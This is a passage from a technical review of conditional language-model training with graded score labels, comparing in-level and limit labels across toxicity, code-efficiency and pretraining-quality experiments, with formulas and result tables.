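Yang and colleagues prefer finer values, arguing that using only a few discrete values, as the fine-tuning method SteerLM does, may limit a model's ability to generalize to higher scores than it saw in training. Their own labels were a compromise, with one decimal place on a scale where most scores lie between −2 and 2, which gives about 40 common values. For a developer with limited data, the current evidence best supports using a few levels described in sentences that include numbers. The numbers let the developer request values the model didn't see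 in training, but the developer still has to test whether the model follows those requests.

### In-level labels and limit labels

All the labels in the table above are in-level labels, meaning that each describes a single score or interval. If a developer trains a model with the label "harm level 3", that label appears only before texts in level 3, so a developer who uses it at deployment is requesting text at that level of harm.

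Developers rarely want this from a permissive threshold. Suppose a fiction-writing service accepts crude dialogue and violent scenes up to harm level 3. If the developer requests level 3 for every story, a user who wants a bedtime story for a small child will also get crude dialogue or violence. The developer could choose a lower level for that user, but would then need to know in advance how harmful each story should be.

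A limit label solves this by covering every text on the acceptable side of a threshold. In training, the label "harm level 3 or lower" goes before texts in levels 1, 2 and 3. A bedtime story in level 1 and a war story in level 3 both meet this limit, so the model can learn to write either one, depending on the prompt.

Conditional probability shows exactly how the two kinds of label are related. Let s be a quality score, for which higher is better, and let τₖ be the lowest score in level k. A text y written in response to a prompt x then scores at least τₖ exactly when its level j is k or higher. Adding up the possibilities for j gives

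p(y | x, s ≥ τₖ) = Σ p(y, j | x, j ≥ k)

where the sum covers all levels j ≥ k. Each term is the probability of getting level j multiplied by the probability of getting text y from that level:

p(y, j | x, j ≥ k) = p(j | x, j ≥ k) × p(y | x, j, j ≥ k)

In the last factor, knowing the exact level j already implies j ≥ k, so the extra condition drops out. The result is

p(y | x, s ≥ τₖ) = Σ p(j | x, j ≥ k) × p(y | x, j)

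again with the sum over j ≥ k. The second factor is what a perfect model would produce for the in-level label j. The limit label therefore produces a mixture of the acceptable levels, weighted by how common each one is among acceptable responses to that prompt.

For example, suppose 50% of the responses at level 3 or above are at level 3, 30% are at level 4 and 20% are at level 5. A model that has learned its labels perfectly would produce the following outputs.

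| Request | Output in level 3 | Output in level 4 | Output in level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 3 or higher | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Level 4 or higher | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Level 5 or higher | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The third row comes from dividing 0.3 and 0.2 by their sum, 0.5. If the average scores in the three levels are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, requesting level 3 gives an average of 0.5, while requesting level 3 or higher gives

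0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.64

At the top level, the in-level label and the limit label describe the same texts.

For a harm score h, where lower is better, the inequality points the other way. If uₖ is the highest score in harm level k, then

p(y | x, h ≤ uₖ) = Σ p(j | x, j ≤ k) × p(y | x, j)

with the sum over j ≤ k. The corpus of Prabhumoye and colleagues gives a sense of the size of the effect. With cuts at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a limit of 0.3 covers the three lowest levels. About 41% of the text under this limit scores below 0.1, 46% between 0.1 and 0.2, and only 13% between 0.2 and 0.3. An in-level label for 0.2 to 0.3 would put all the output in that last range.

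Limit labels on harm also reduce one danger of conditional training. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request harmful values from a model trained with any conditional method. If a model trains only with upper limits on harm, none of its labels applies only to the most harmful text. The most lenient limit covers the whole dataset, so a user who chooses it requests roughly what a model without labels would produce.

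### What determines where the output falls below a limit

The weights in the mixture depend on the prompt. If nearly all responses to a question about cooking pasta are in harm level 1, raising the limit to level 3 changes very little. After an insult, most of the permitted responses might be in levels 2 and 3. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore still push the output toward the limit, and a well-trained label only stops the output from exceeding it.

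The weights also depend on how the developer selects training examples. If the developer repeats texts from rare harmful levels so that every level is the same size, a third of the text under a limit at level 3 comes from level 3 itself. In the example based on Prabhumoye and colleagues' corpus, the share was 13%. A developer who wants output close to the natural distribution should keep the natural shares within each limit label, even if some levels are small.

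Researchers first studied this kind of label outside language modeling. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed training an agent to take a reward as input and predict which actions led to it. An additional input, "morethan", changed the command from obtaining a certain reward to obtaining more than it. An episode with a reward of 8 could then serve as an example of getting more than 4, 6 or 7. He noted that many more sequences of actions exceed a given reward than match it exactly.

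*Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) tested commands to get less than, exactly or more than a stated reward. In the simplest task, the agent chose one of six levers, and lever i always gave a reward of i. With "exactly", the agent usually chose the matching lever. With "less than", it tended to choose the lever just below the stated reward, and with "more than", lever 6.

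The pattern changed in CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. There, "more than" gave rewards only slightly above the stated value, and "less than" gave rewards far below it. Ashley and colleagues suspect that the mix of training samples caused the difference. The lever task kept only the 100 most recent episodes, which increasingly had high rewards, while CartPole kept every episode. Both agents learned what the limits meant, but the limits didn't determine where in the allowed range the rewards fell.

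A developer can also get this mixture from in-level labels if the model was trained to predict its own control tokens, a step Fan and colleagues left out for labels placed before the text. With five harm levels and a limit at level 3, the developer would set the probabilities of the tokens for levels 4 and 5 to zero and rescale the other three to add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities are the model's estimates of p(j | x, j ≤ 3). Korbak and colleagues did something similar with two tokens by setting the probability of "bad" to zero.

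### Limit labels for language models

Li and colleagues applied limit labels to language models. They divided the scores in each dataset into five levels of equal size and paired each text with every threshold it met. A text in level 3 appeared three times, labeled "level 1 or higher," "level 2 or higher," and "level 3 or higher." The average text met three thresholds, so the dataset became three times as large.

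They then removed all thresholds below the median score, because they only planned to request high-quality text. With five equal levels, the thresholds lie at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles, so only the top two should remain. Texts in the bottom 60% would meet neither and drop out of training. Texts in the top fifth would appear twice, and those in the fifth below it would appear once.

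The labels were either special tokens or sentences. One sentence begins "Generate a response with a non-toxicity score greater than 0.80" and then explains the scale. The non-toxicity score is the reverse of Perspective's toxicity score, so a higher score means less toxic text.

For the toxicity experiment, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct respond to 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the responses. They fine-tuned the model on these responses and tested it on 5,000 other prompts that weren't toxic. The code experiment used 20,000 pairs of problems and solutions from Mercury, a benchmark that compares the speed of Python programs with reference solutions. In both experiments, the researchers requested the highest level or threshold. The table gives averages over three training runs. A prompt counts toward the second column if at least one of its five responses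 scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

| Training | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic response | Programs passing tests | Code efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, best 25% of the data | 0.139 | 3.2% | 72.3% | 0.563 |
| No labels, same repeated texts as for limit labels | 0.132 | 2.9% | 72.7% | 0.598 |
| In-level labels, tokens | 0.134 | 2.7% | 71.8% | 0.650 |
| In-level labels, sentences | 0.129 | 2.7% | 73.1% | 0.662 |
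| Limit labels, tokens | 0.125 | 2.5% | 76.4% | 0.676 |
| Limit labels, sentences | 0.115 | 1.9% | 77.7% | 0.714 |

Limit labels with sentences also beat the other methods that trained on a fixed dataset. For toxicity, the strongest of these other methods was LLMEraser, which removes unwanted behavior and had an average maximum of 0.131. For code, the strongest was a form of fine-tuning that gives better examples more weight. It had an efficiency of 0.602, compared with 0.498 for direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

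Methods that kept generating and scoring new text during training did better still. PPO reached 0.102 for toxicity and 0.719 for code efficiency, and Quark, which also uses score levels as labels, reached 0.107 and 0.730. But PPO took longer to train than limit labels: 12.9 hours versus 8.1 on the toxicity task, and 24.5 hours versus 12.4 on the code task.

The second row of the table is a control for duplication, which uses the same repeated texts without labels. Its toxicity score of 0.132 differs from the 0.125 for limit labels with tokens by no more than the standard deviation between the control's training runs. For code the gap is much larger, 0.598 against 0.676, so the labels contributed something beyond repeating the better examples.

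Sentences improved the results further, partly because they included an explanation of the scale. Without it, toxicity rose from 0.115 to 0.119 and code efficiency fell from 0.714 to 0.703. Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to what the model had already learned about language. However, they don't compare against the original model with the same sentence in its prompt, so it's unclear how much of the low toxicity came from the instruction alone.

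Results were similar in other settings, with some variation. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with fine-tuning without labels, limit labels with sentences reduced toxicity from 0.113 to 0.104 and raised code efficiency from 0.515 to 0.610. In-level labels with tokens scored 0.501 on code, slightly worse than no labels. Limit labels also gave the best results in a third experiment, where the models recommended music to Amazon customers based on their past purchases and the scores were the customers' ratings.

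Li and colleagues also varied the number of levels. Adding levels generally improved the results until the top level had too few examples, and then performance declined. Some of the improvement could come from a stricter top level rather than from finer labels. With levels of equal size, the top level contains the best 20% of texts if there are five levels and the best 10% if there are ten. The experiment also measured only requests for the top level, so it doesn't show whether each added level gives a distinct result, which matters more to a developer who wants to choose among many thresholds.

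### Can a limit label beat the top level's average?

Li and colleagues claim that limit labels let a model do better than the average text in its top level. They argue that in-level labels teach the model to imitate the texts in each level, including the weaker ones, whereas limit labels teach it a general pattern of reaching higher standards, which it could then continue beyond its training examples.

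The mixture formula gives no reason to expect this. At the highest threshold, the sum has only one term, so the limit label and the in-level label have the same training texts. In the example above, both give an average score of 0.9. Two models that learn these labels perfectly will produce the same output.

The researchers accept this point and even provide a proof. Let r̄ be the average score of the texts with a given label and J the average score of the model's responses to the same prompts. If scores range from 0 to 1, then

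|J − r̄| ≤ √(ε/2)

where ε is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's responses are from the distribution of the training texts. For ε = 0.02, the two averages can differ by at most 0.1. As the model fits its data better, ε approaches zero and J approaches r̄, whichever kind of label the developer uses.

This limit is loose for long responses because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average divergence of 0.02 per token over 100 tokens gives ε = 2, and the formula then allows a difference of 1, which is the whole scale. The limit also covers only prompts like those in the training data. Li and colleagues base their claim on new prompts, where training on several thresholds at once could change how the model generalizes, but only experiments can show whether it does.

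Their experiments don't establish it. They show that limit labels gave better results than in-level labels, but don't compare the outputs with the top level's average on similar prompts. With a label specifying an efficiency score above 0.82, the model's programs averaged 0.714. If 0.82 was a training threshold, the model scored below the top level's average, which must have been higher than 0.82. But failed programs lowered the model's average, and those that passed averaged about 0.92. A fair test would need the same breakdown for the top level's training programs.

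The advantage of limit labels over in-level labels depends on removing the lower thresholds. When Li and colleagues kept all five thresholds, the average maximum toxicity for limit labels rose to 0.173 with tokens and 0.156 with sentences, worse than the in-level results of 0.134 and 0.129. For code, the efficiency scores were 0.634 and 0.658, slightly below the in-level scores of 0.650 and 0.662. They describe removing thresholds only for limit labels, so some of the improvement in the main table may come from concentrating training on better text. Training in-level labels on just the top two levels would help separate the effect of the label type from that of the better text.

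### Looser thresholds

A developer who wants an adjustable threshold needs the lenient settings that Li and colleagues removed. With only the top two thresholds left, a model has no label for "better than the worst 20%", and it never trains on most of the text that would qualify for such a label. Li and colleagues tested different cutoffs for the filter, but they still judged the models by their performance at high quality.

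They also tried thresholds that weren't in the training data, by multiplying the highest trained threshold by factors from 1.04 to 1.24. The smallest factor, for example, raised a threshold of 0.80 to 0.83. Performance improved slightly at first and then declined as the factor increased. All of these thresholds were stricter than any in training, and none fell between two trained ones, although Li and colleagues call them "interpolated". Developers who ask for a stricter standard than the model was trained on can therefore get worse output.

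The poor results with all five thresholds may partly reflect how few examples the top label had. If every text appears once for each threshold it meets, the label for level 1 or higher accounts for a third of the training examples and the label for level 5 for only a fifteenth. With just the top two thresholds, the label for level 5 accounts for a third. A model that has to handle both strict and lenient requests would need training examples balanced better across the labels.

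Using each text once, with one of its valid labels chosen at random, distorts the mixture. A text in level 3 has three valid labels and a text in level 5 has five, so the level 3 text is more likely to get the label for level 3 or higher. With the earlier shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the texts with this label would be about 59% level 3, 27% level 4 and 14% level 5. The model would learn to stay closer to the minimum than it would with the original shares.

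The developer can avoid this by choosing the label first and then drawing a text at random from all those that meet it. Each threshold can then have any number of examples, and the levels within it stay in their natural proportions.

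## Training with levels from pretraining through fine-tuning

Where the labels go in the training data and how often they appear determine whether the finished model works with a label, without one, or both.

### Placing the labels

A label in front of a passage takes up room in the model's input. Prabhumoye and colleagues used models with an input limit of 2,048 tokens and samples of 2,000 tokens, which left 48 for the label. They trained the unlabeled model on the same samples, with filler tokens in the remaining space, so the labels didn't displace any text.

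Scoring whole documents creates two further problems. A document longer than the model's input must span several training sequences, and only the first will have the label unless the developer repeats it. Short documents often share a sequence, so the label of one can influence predictions about the next. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* avoids both problems by starting each sequence at the beginning of a document, which means discarding some text, and by preventing the model from using one document to predict another. The second measure also made a 1.6-billion-parameter model train 25% faster.

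### Leaving some text unlabeled

A model that always trains with labels can do badly without them. In one test from *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, every training document began with its web address. Without an address at test time, the model scored 28.8 on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, while an ordinary model scored 42.7.

They solved this by leaving the addresses out of the last 10% of training, continuing from the same checkpoint and learning-rate schedule. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks with no address in the prompt. Ordinary training gave 55.7 on the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences are uncertain.

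The addresses still had an effect after this unlabeled phase. When the researchers gave the model an invented address to suit each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com, its average score rose to 57.2, while the ordinary model's average barely changed. On a test of commonsense questions, the model scored 54.7 without an address, 60.9 with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. A short unlabeled phase can therefore make a model usable without labels while keeping the labels effective, although the researchers did not show this for ordered levels.

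Alternatively, the developer can mix unlabeled text into all of training, as Korbak and colleagues did with 1% of their sentences. If the developer drops labels at random, unlabeled text has the same mix of scores as the rest of the corpus, and the developer can request that mix at deployment by omitting the label. If the developer instead chooses which labels to drop based on the scores, a missing label also indicates something about the score.

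In the experiments of Prabhumoye and colleagues, a missing label meant that the text was probably not toxic. They labeled 90% of the samples that scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity and none of those between 0.1 and 0.5. They labeled 50% of the samples below 0.1 in one method and 90% in another. About 79% of all samples had no label in the first method, and about 65% in the second. By these figures, only about 0.5% of the unlabeled samples in the first method and 0.6% in the second scored 0.5 or higher, compared with 4.14% of the whole corpus. This may explain why the models trained this way were slightly less toxic than an ordinary model even without a label.

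Random omission doesn't give the developer this benefit, because the unlabeled mode has no threshold. Anyone who can remove the label can therefore bypass the limit.

### Predicting the label

A label can be used to request a kind of text whether or not the model was trained to predict the label itself. Korbak and colleagues trained their model to predict its control tokens as well as the text, and Cui and colleagues also include labels in the pretraining objective. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* leaves them out, because predicting the web addresses it uses as labels slightly hurt benchmark results in preliminary experiments.

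What the model learns from predicting a label depends on where the label is. A label at the start of a document has no text before it, so the model can only learn how common each label is. If the label comes between a prompt and a response, the model can learn which levels are likely for that prompt, which a developer needs to know to build a limit out of in-level labels. If the label appears inside the text, the model can learn to recognize harm in the words around it.

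*Safety Pretraining* uses two classifiers to score each text for harm from 0 to 5 and keeps the higher score, but its harm tag doesn't record that score. The researchers tried tagging 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and 5% made the model safest.

Safe text has no tag, so a developer can't request it with a label. The researchers instead use the tag for harmful text in a procedure they call Safe Beam Search. The model keeps several candidate continuations, and after each step the procedure checks how probable the tag is as the next token. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability and keeps the most fluent of the rest. Because it always discards half, however high or low the probabilities are, it steers away from harm without enforcing any particular limit.

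### Score labels and instructions in an early experiment

Prabhumoye and colleagues compared two ways of labeling toxicity during pretraining. The score method put "toxicity: 0.1" before samples that scored below 0.1 and "toxicity: 0.5" before those that scored 0.5 or higher. The instruction method used one of three phrases for each group, such as "This is a non-toxic post." Their filtering method removed every sample that scored 0.5 or higher and replaced it with a less toxic one, so that all models trained on the same number of samples.

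They tested the models on about 100,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. The table gives the results for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 150 million samples. A prompt counts toward the fourth column if at least one of its continuations was toxic.

| Training | Label at test time | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
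|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.44 | 37% |
| Filtering | None | 0.41 | 31% |
| Score labels | None | 0.42 | 34% |
| Score labels | "toxicity: 0.1" | 0.32 | 16% |
| Instructions | None | 0.42 | 34% |
| Instructions | Non-toxic instruction | 0.31 | 14% |

Most of the benefit came from using the label at test time. The result also held for a larger, 8.3-billion-parameter model, where the non-toxic instruction reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 35% to 11%, while filtering reduced it only to 28%. With 357-million-parameter models, filtering more strictly by lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.35 reduced the share from 29% to 23%, which was still higher than the 15% with the instruction.

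Score labels and instructions both reduced general ability only slightly. On five language benchmarks, the 1.3-billion-parameter models averaged 54.4 with ordinary training, 53.9 with score labels and 53.7 with instructions. The researchers compare this with DExperts, a method that uses two extra models to adjust token probabilities during generation. DExperts reduced toxicity slightly more than instructions did, but lowered benchmark accuracy by 15%.

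In the table, the instructions did better than the scores, but they also appeared on more text. When the researchers put the score label on 90% of the samples scoring below 0.1 instead of 50%, the smaller model gave a toxic continuation for 14% of prompts, about the same as the 15% for instructions. Its accuracy fell slightly on the language benchmarks and more on tests of detecting social bias.

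The larger model also needed fewer labeled examples. In the runs with 96 million samples, the researchers reduced the share of the corpus with a non-toxic instruction from 31% to 3.8%. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation rose from 15% to 23% for the 357-million-parameter model but stayed at 15% for the 1.3-billion-parameter one. This is encouraging for developers who have few examples of some levels, though the larger model's share did rise in a longer training run, from 14% to 18%.

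The score labels have only two values, although they look like points on a scale. A sample that scored 0.8 got the label "toxicity: 0.5", and at test time the researchers never requested 0.5 or any value between the two labels. They leave degrees of toxicity to future work. The experiment therefore shows that a label in ordinary words or numbers can reduce toxicity, as a good-or-bad tag does, but it does not show that a developer can choose how much toxicity to allow.

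Their smaller test of two-decimal scores, which also left out the middle range, reduced the probability of a toxic continuation by only 7%, compared with 36% for the two fixed values. This is weak evidence against finer labels. The main results report a 49.8% reduction rather than 36% for what appears to be the same fixed-value model, and the researchers don't say which score they requested from the raw-score model. If they requested 0.1 again, that label had hardly ever appeared in training, because the low-toxicity texts now had labels from 0.00 to 0.09.

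### Five quality labels in larger models

Cui and colleagues tested a set of levels in a method called Introspective Training. Before each scored document, they put a phrase ranging from "[low]" to "[high]", written in ordinary words instead of new vocabulary items. In a second version, they replaced the phrase with the judge's written critique of the document.

The main experiment started with a 7.5-billion-parameter model already trained on 95 billion tokens, and continued training it on about 106 billion tokens of Dolmino, a mixture of web text, math, code and other material. Only two sources were labeled, one of math and one of code. These made up 15% of the text but about 22% of the training tokens, because the model trained on the math about twice. The table shows accuracy on two sets of math problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and two sets of programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP),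 along with the average over these and four general benchmarks.

| Training and label at test time | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.7 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 52.5 | 46.8 |
| Labeled training, no label | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| Low | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Medium-low | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| Medium | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
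| Medium-high | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| High | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

Without a label, the model did no better than an ordinary one, so the improvement came from the request. The average rose with each level up to medium-high, then fell.

The headline result of 53.1 comes from the label with the best average on these same benchmarks. The researchers gave the ordinary model the same choice of labels, so the comparison wasn't one-sided, but a developer normally has to choose a label before seeing the test results. The obvious choice, "high", would still have given 51.7, 4.9 points better than ordinary training, so most of the gain doesn't depend on picking the best label afterward.

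The judge graded documents for qualities such as style and expertise, not accuracy. The table doesn't show whether a request for "medium" produces text the judge would grade as medium.

The MBPP results show that a label can affect habits unrelated to quality. In the original version of the test, the model scored 49.6 without a label and 21.8 with "high". The test calls each function by a fixed name, such as "find_Volume", but the "high" label led the model to write longer names, such as "calculate_triangular_prism_volume". With this label, 58.3% of its programs used the wrong function name, compared with 3.9% without one. The researchers then added the function's name and inputs to the prompt, which raised the score with "high" to 59.4 and the score without a label to 52.1. They used this version for their other results.

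A model that continued training on a single code dataset did best on both programming tests when conditioned on "medium-low", scoring 44.8 on HumanEval compared with 36.0 for "high". Only about 3.5% of the dataset was in the top level, and Cui and colleagues found those examples narrower and more formulaic. With "high", 11.7% of the model's MBPP programs failed because they tried to import unavailable software, compared with 4.1% with "medium-low". A rare level can thus teach the model what a few unusual documents have in common, as well as what the score measures.

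Labeling all of Dolmino, rather than just the two sources, barely changed the average, which was 53.2. It raised the GSM8K score to 68.5 but lowered MATH and HumanEval by more than 10 points each. Cui and colleagues suspect that the GSM8K score rose because Dolmino included GSM8K's training problems, and that quality scores are less reliable on general web text.

Written critiques raised the average further, to 55.7, although MATH fell from 51.6 to 46.5. The researchers tried 50 critiques on the benchmarks and reported the best one. A good critique also raised the ordinary model's average, from 46.8 to 49.6, so the fair comparison is between 49.6 and 55.7. A critique can explain why a document is good or bad, but it doesn't rank documents, so it is harder to use as an adjustable threshold.

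Cui and colleagues also compared labeling with filtering. They trained models with labels on the top level of a math dataset, the top two levels, and the top three. Adding the lower levels improved results at every amount of compute. The model trained on the top level alone got worse in the longest runs, apparently because its training repeated the same few documents too often. These results are encouraging for developers who want adjustable thresholds, since the lenient settings require keeping lower-quality text anyway.

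### When to introduce the labels

Labels can help from the start of training. Cui and colleagues trained the 7.5-billion-parameter model on Dolmino from scratch, and adding labels to the same two sources raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 43.1 to 48.7. Only its ARC-Challenge score fell, from 58.1 to 56.1.

They also introduced labels very late in training. They took a 12-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 12 or 18 trillion tokens and continued training it on math or code, with and without labels, for up to about 34 billion more tokens.

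| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 trillion tokens | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| Continued without labels | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| Continued with labels | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| After 18 trillion tokens | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| Continued without labels | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| Continued with labels | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

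When continued training started from 12 trillion tokens, labels improved every result. When it started from 18 trillion, both math scores fell, though they fell less with labels. On MBPP, the labeled model ended 4.7 points below the unlabeled one and also below its own starting point. Cui and colleagues don't give results for each label or say which label they used, either for these models or for the one they trained from scratch.

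The best point in pretraining to introduce safety labels depends on how the developer uses the model. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They used the harm tag from *Safety Pretraining* together with its other changes to the data, such as rewriting harmful text to explain the danger and adding examples of refusals. They introduced the tag and these changes at the start of training, after 20% or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. A fourth model trained only on safe text.

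The researchers measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. With ordinary sampling, introducing the changes after 20% or 60% of training usually gave the safest models, and training only on safe text gave the least safe base model. With Safe Beam Search, which depends on the model's predictions of the tag, starting at the beginning of training generally worked best. Starting early also made it easier to tell safe from harmful text using the model's internal activations.

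However, when the researchers added strings of characters they had optimized to defeat each model's safeguards, Safe Beam Search worked better with a start at 20% or 60%.

These results favor early labels if the developer plans to use the labels at deployment. But a model that starts earlier also sees more safety data, so the amount of data could explain some of the benefit. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data didn't always produce a safer model, which suggests that timing matters too but doesn't separate the two effects. The study also didn't test levels, since its tag only marks text as harmful.

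Introducing levels later in training did not improve the models' general ability. They averaged 37.2% on seven benchmarks when levels were introduced at the beginning, 36.7% when they were introduced 20% of the way through, and 35.6% at 60%.

### Carrying the labels into fine-tuning

During supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from example conversations. Cui and colleagues scored each conversation as a whole and put its label in the system message, the text a developer places before a conversation to set the model's behavior. Models normally aren't trained to predict the system message at this stage, so the model learned to respond to the label without learning to generate it. This suits deployment because the developer can set the label where users don't normally have control.

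The gains were smaller than in pretraining. Labels raised the average score over 12 benchmarks from 36.5 to 37.7 with a general dataset, from 49.2 to 50.0 with OpenThinker, a reasoning dataset, and from 43.7 to 45.4 with a set of long examples. Replacing the pointwise labels with pairwise ones raised the score for long examples to 46.1. On OpenThinker, the coding average fell by 0.9 points. Cui and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to careful data selection, which had already removed most of the differences in quality.

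Even these gains may not all come from labels in fine-tuning. According to the researchers' description of the setup, the labeled runs started from the checkpoint trained on Dolmino with labels, and the unlabeled runs from the one trained without them, so part of the labeled models' advantage may predate fine-tuning. To find out, the researchers would have had to fine-tune the labeled checkpoint both with and without labels. That test would also show whether ordinary fine-tuning makes a model forget what its levels mean.

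*Safety Pretraining* used less tagged data to keep its tag working, adding 10% of the available tagged responses from a safety dataset to the fine-tuning data. The researchers then fine-tuned the model again on GSM8K, without safety examples, to see how well its safety training would persist.

After this second round, a model with ordinary pretraining complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Adding rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons to pretraining reduced this to 20.0%, and adding the tag reduced it further to about 8%. When the researchers introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, the figure was about 30%. However, they say that model had standard pretraining, which suggests it also lacked the other data changes, so the timing of the tag may explain only part of the gap between 8% and 30%. The gap is also relevant to whether fine-tuning can give an existing label a new meaning.

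### The cost of scoring

Labels add little to the cost of training itself, because each one is only a few tokens long. The main expense is the scorer. Cui and colleagues estimate the total number of arithmetic operations as

C = 6NT + 2N′T′

where N is the number of parameters in the trained model, T is the number of training tokens, N′ is the number of parameters in the judge and T′ is the number of tokens it processes. The factor is 6 for training because the model has to compute its predictions and then work backward to adjust its parameters, while the judge only computes predictions.

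For a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 106 billion tokens, training takes

6 × (7.5 × 10⁹) × (106 × 10⁹) = 4.77 × 10²¹ operations

The compute needed for scoring depends on which parameter count goes into the formula. The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for any one token. Cui and colleagues don't say which number they used. The table shows the result for each, counting only the text that the judge reads.

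| Text scored | Operations with N′ = 3 billion | Share of training cost | Operations with N′ = 30 billion | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 106 billion tokens | 0.64 × 10²¹ | 13% | 6.36 × 10²¹ | 133% |
| 15%, or 15.9 billion tokens | 0.10 × 10²¹ | 2% | 0.95 × 10²¹ | 20% |

The smaller number is the better estimate of how much work the judge does. It also fits the researchers' statement that scoring 15% of the text took a small fraction of the compute used for training.

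The actual compute is higher because T′ also includes the rubric, which the judge reads each time, and the text the judge writes. This judge reasons about each document before grading it, then explains every grade. If a document has 1,000 tokens, the rubric has 500 and the judge writes 1,000, the judge processes 2.5 times as many tokens as the document contains. Scoring 15% of the text then takes 5% as much compute as training, instead of 2%, and scoring all of it takes 33% instead of 13%.

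Cui and colleagues include the compute used for scoring when they compare their method with ordinary training. They report that training with labels reached the same benchmark accuracy with up to 2.8 times less compute. This figure depends on the benchmark and on the parameter count they used for the judge, but when 15% of the text is scored, the labels save at least as much compute as scoring uses with either parameter count.

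A developer who only needs a harm score can spend much less. Dividing the two parts of the formula gives

scoring cost / training cost = (N′ / N) × (T′ / T) / 3

A classifier with 100 million parameters could score all 106 billion tokens using about 0.4% of the compute needed for training. The developer needs to score text that appears several times in training only once, and can reuse the scores for the next model.

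## Testing whether output follows the requested level

After training a model with levels, a developer has to check whether a request for level 3 produces level 3 text. The main tool is the requested-versus-measured curve. To draw it, the developer requests each level for the same prompts, samples several outputs for each prompt, scores them, and plots the scores against the requested level. Researchers who train control policies draw a similar curve with a cost limit in place of the level.

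### Reading the curve

The table shows hypothetical results for a model with five in-level labels for harm.

| Requested level | Score range | Average score | Outputs within the range | Score exceeded by 1% of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1 | 0.06 | 88% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.16 | 52% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.17 | 24% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.19 | 9% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.5 or higher | 0.62 | 71% | 0.97 |

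The average score rises with every level, but the levels are poorly spaced. Levels 2, 3 and 4 produce nearly the same text, and then the average jumps by 0.43 at the next level. A developer who wants text scoring about 0.4 has no label that reliably produces it. Single summary numbers can hide this uneven spacing. Here, the rank correlation between requested level and average score is 1, and the ordinary correlation is 0.83.

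The spread of scores within a level matters as much as the average. At level 1, one output in a hundred scores above 0.31, which belongs in level 4, even though the average is 0.06. Outputs at two levels can also break a limit equally often but with different severity. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) therefore grades unsafe responses separately, on a four-step scale from negligible to high harm. Unsafe responses from models trained to give safe answers received fewer moderate and high grades than those from models trained mainly to refuse.

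If the label in the third row were a limit, meaning "0.3 or lower", an average of 0.17 would be fine, because the outputs should be a mixture of all the acceptable levels. The developer would instead check how many outputs score above 0.3, and whether raising the limit brings back the milder kinds of text that the stricter limit ruled out.

Levels with few training examples warrant extra samples, because a model may have learned those labels from a narrow set of documents, as happened with the top quality level in one of Cui and colleagues' code datasets. Writing the number of training examples beside each point on the curve helps show whether the weak points are also the ones with few examples.

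### Quark

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the most direct evidence on graded harm labels. The researchers had GPT-2 Large write continuations for 85,000 prompts, scored them for toxicity with Perspective and put them in a pool. They sorted the pool by score, divided it into five groups of equal size and gave each group its own control token. They then trained the model on the pool with these tokens in front of the prompts. For the next round, they sampled new continuations using the token for the least toxic group, added them to the pool and sorted it again.

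For a continuation y from group k, training maximizes

log p(y | x, rₖ) − β × Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p)

where x is the prompt and rₖ is the group's token. The sum runs over the positions in the continuation, and each term measures how far the new model's predictions p have moved from the original model's predictions p₀. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original, which makes the text more fluent but slightly more toxic.

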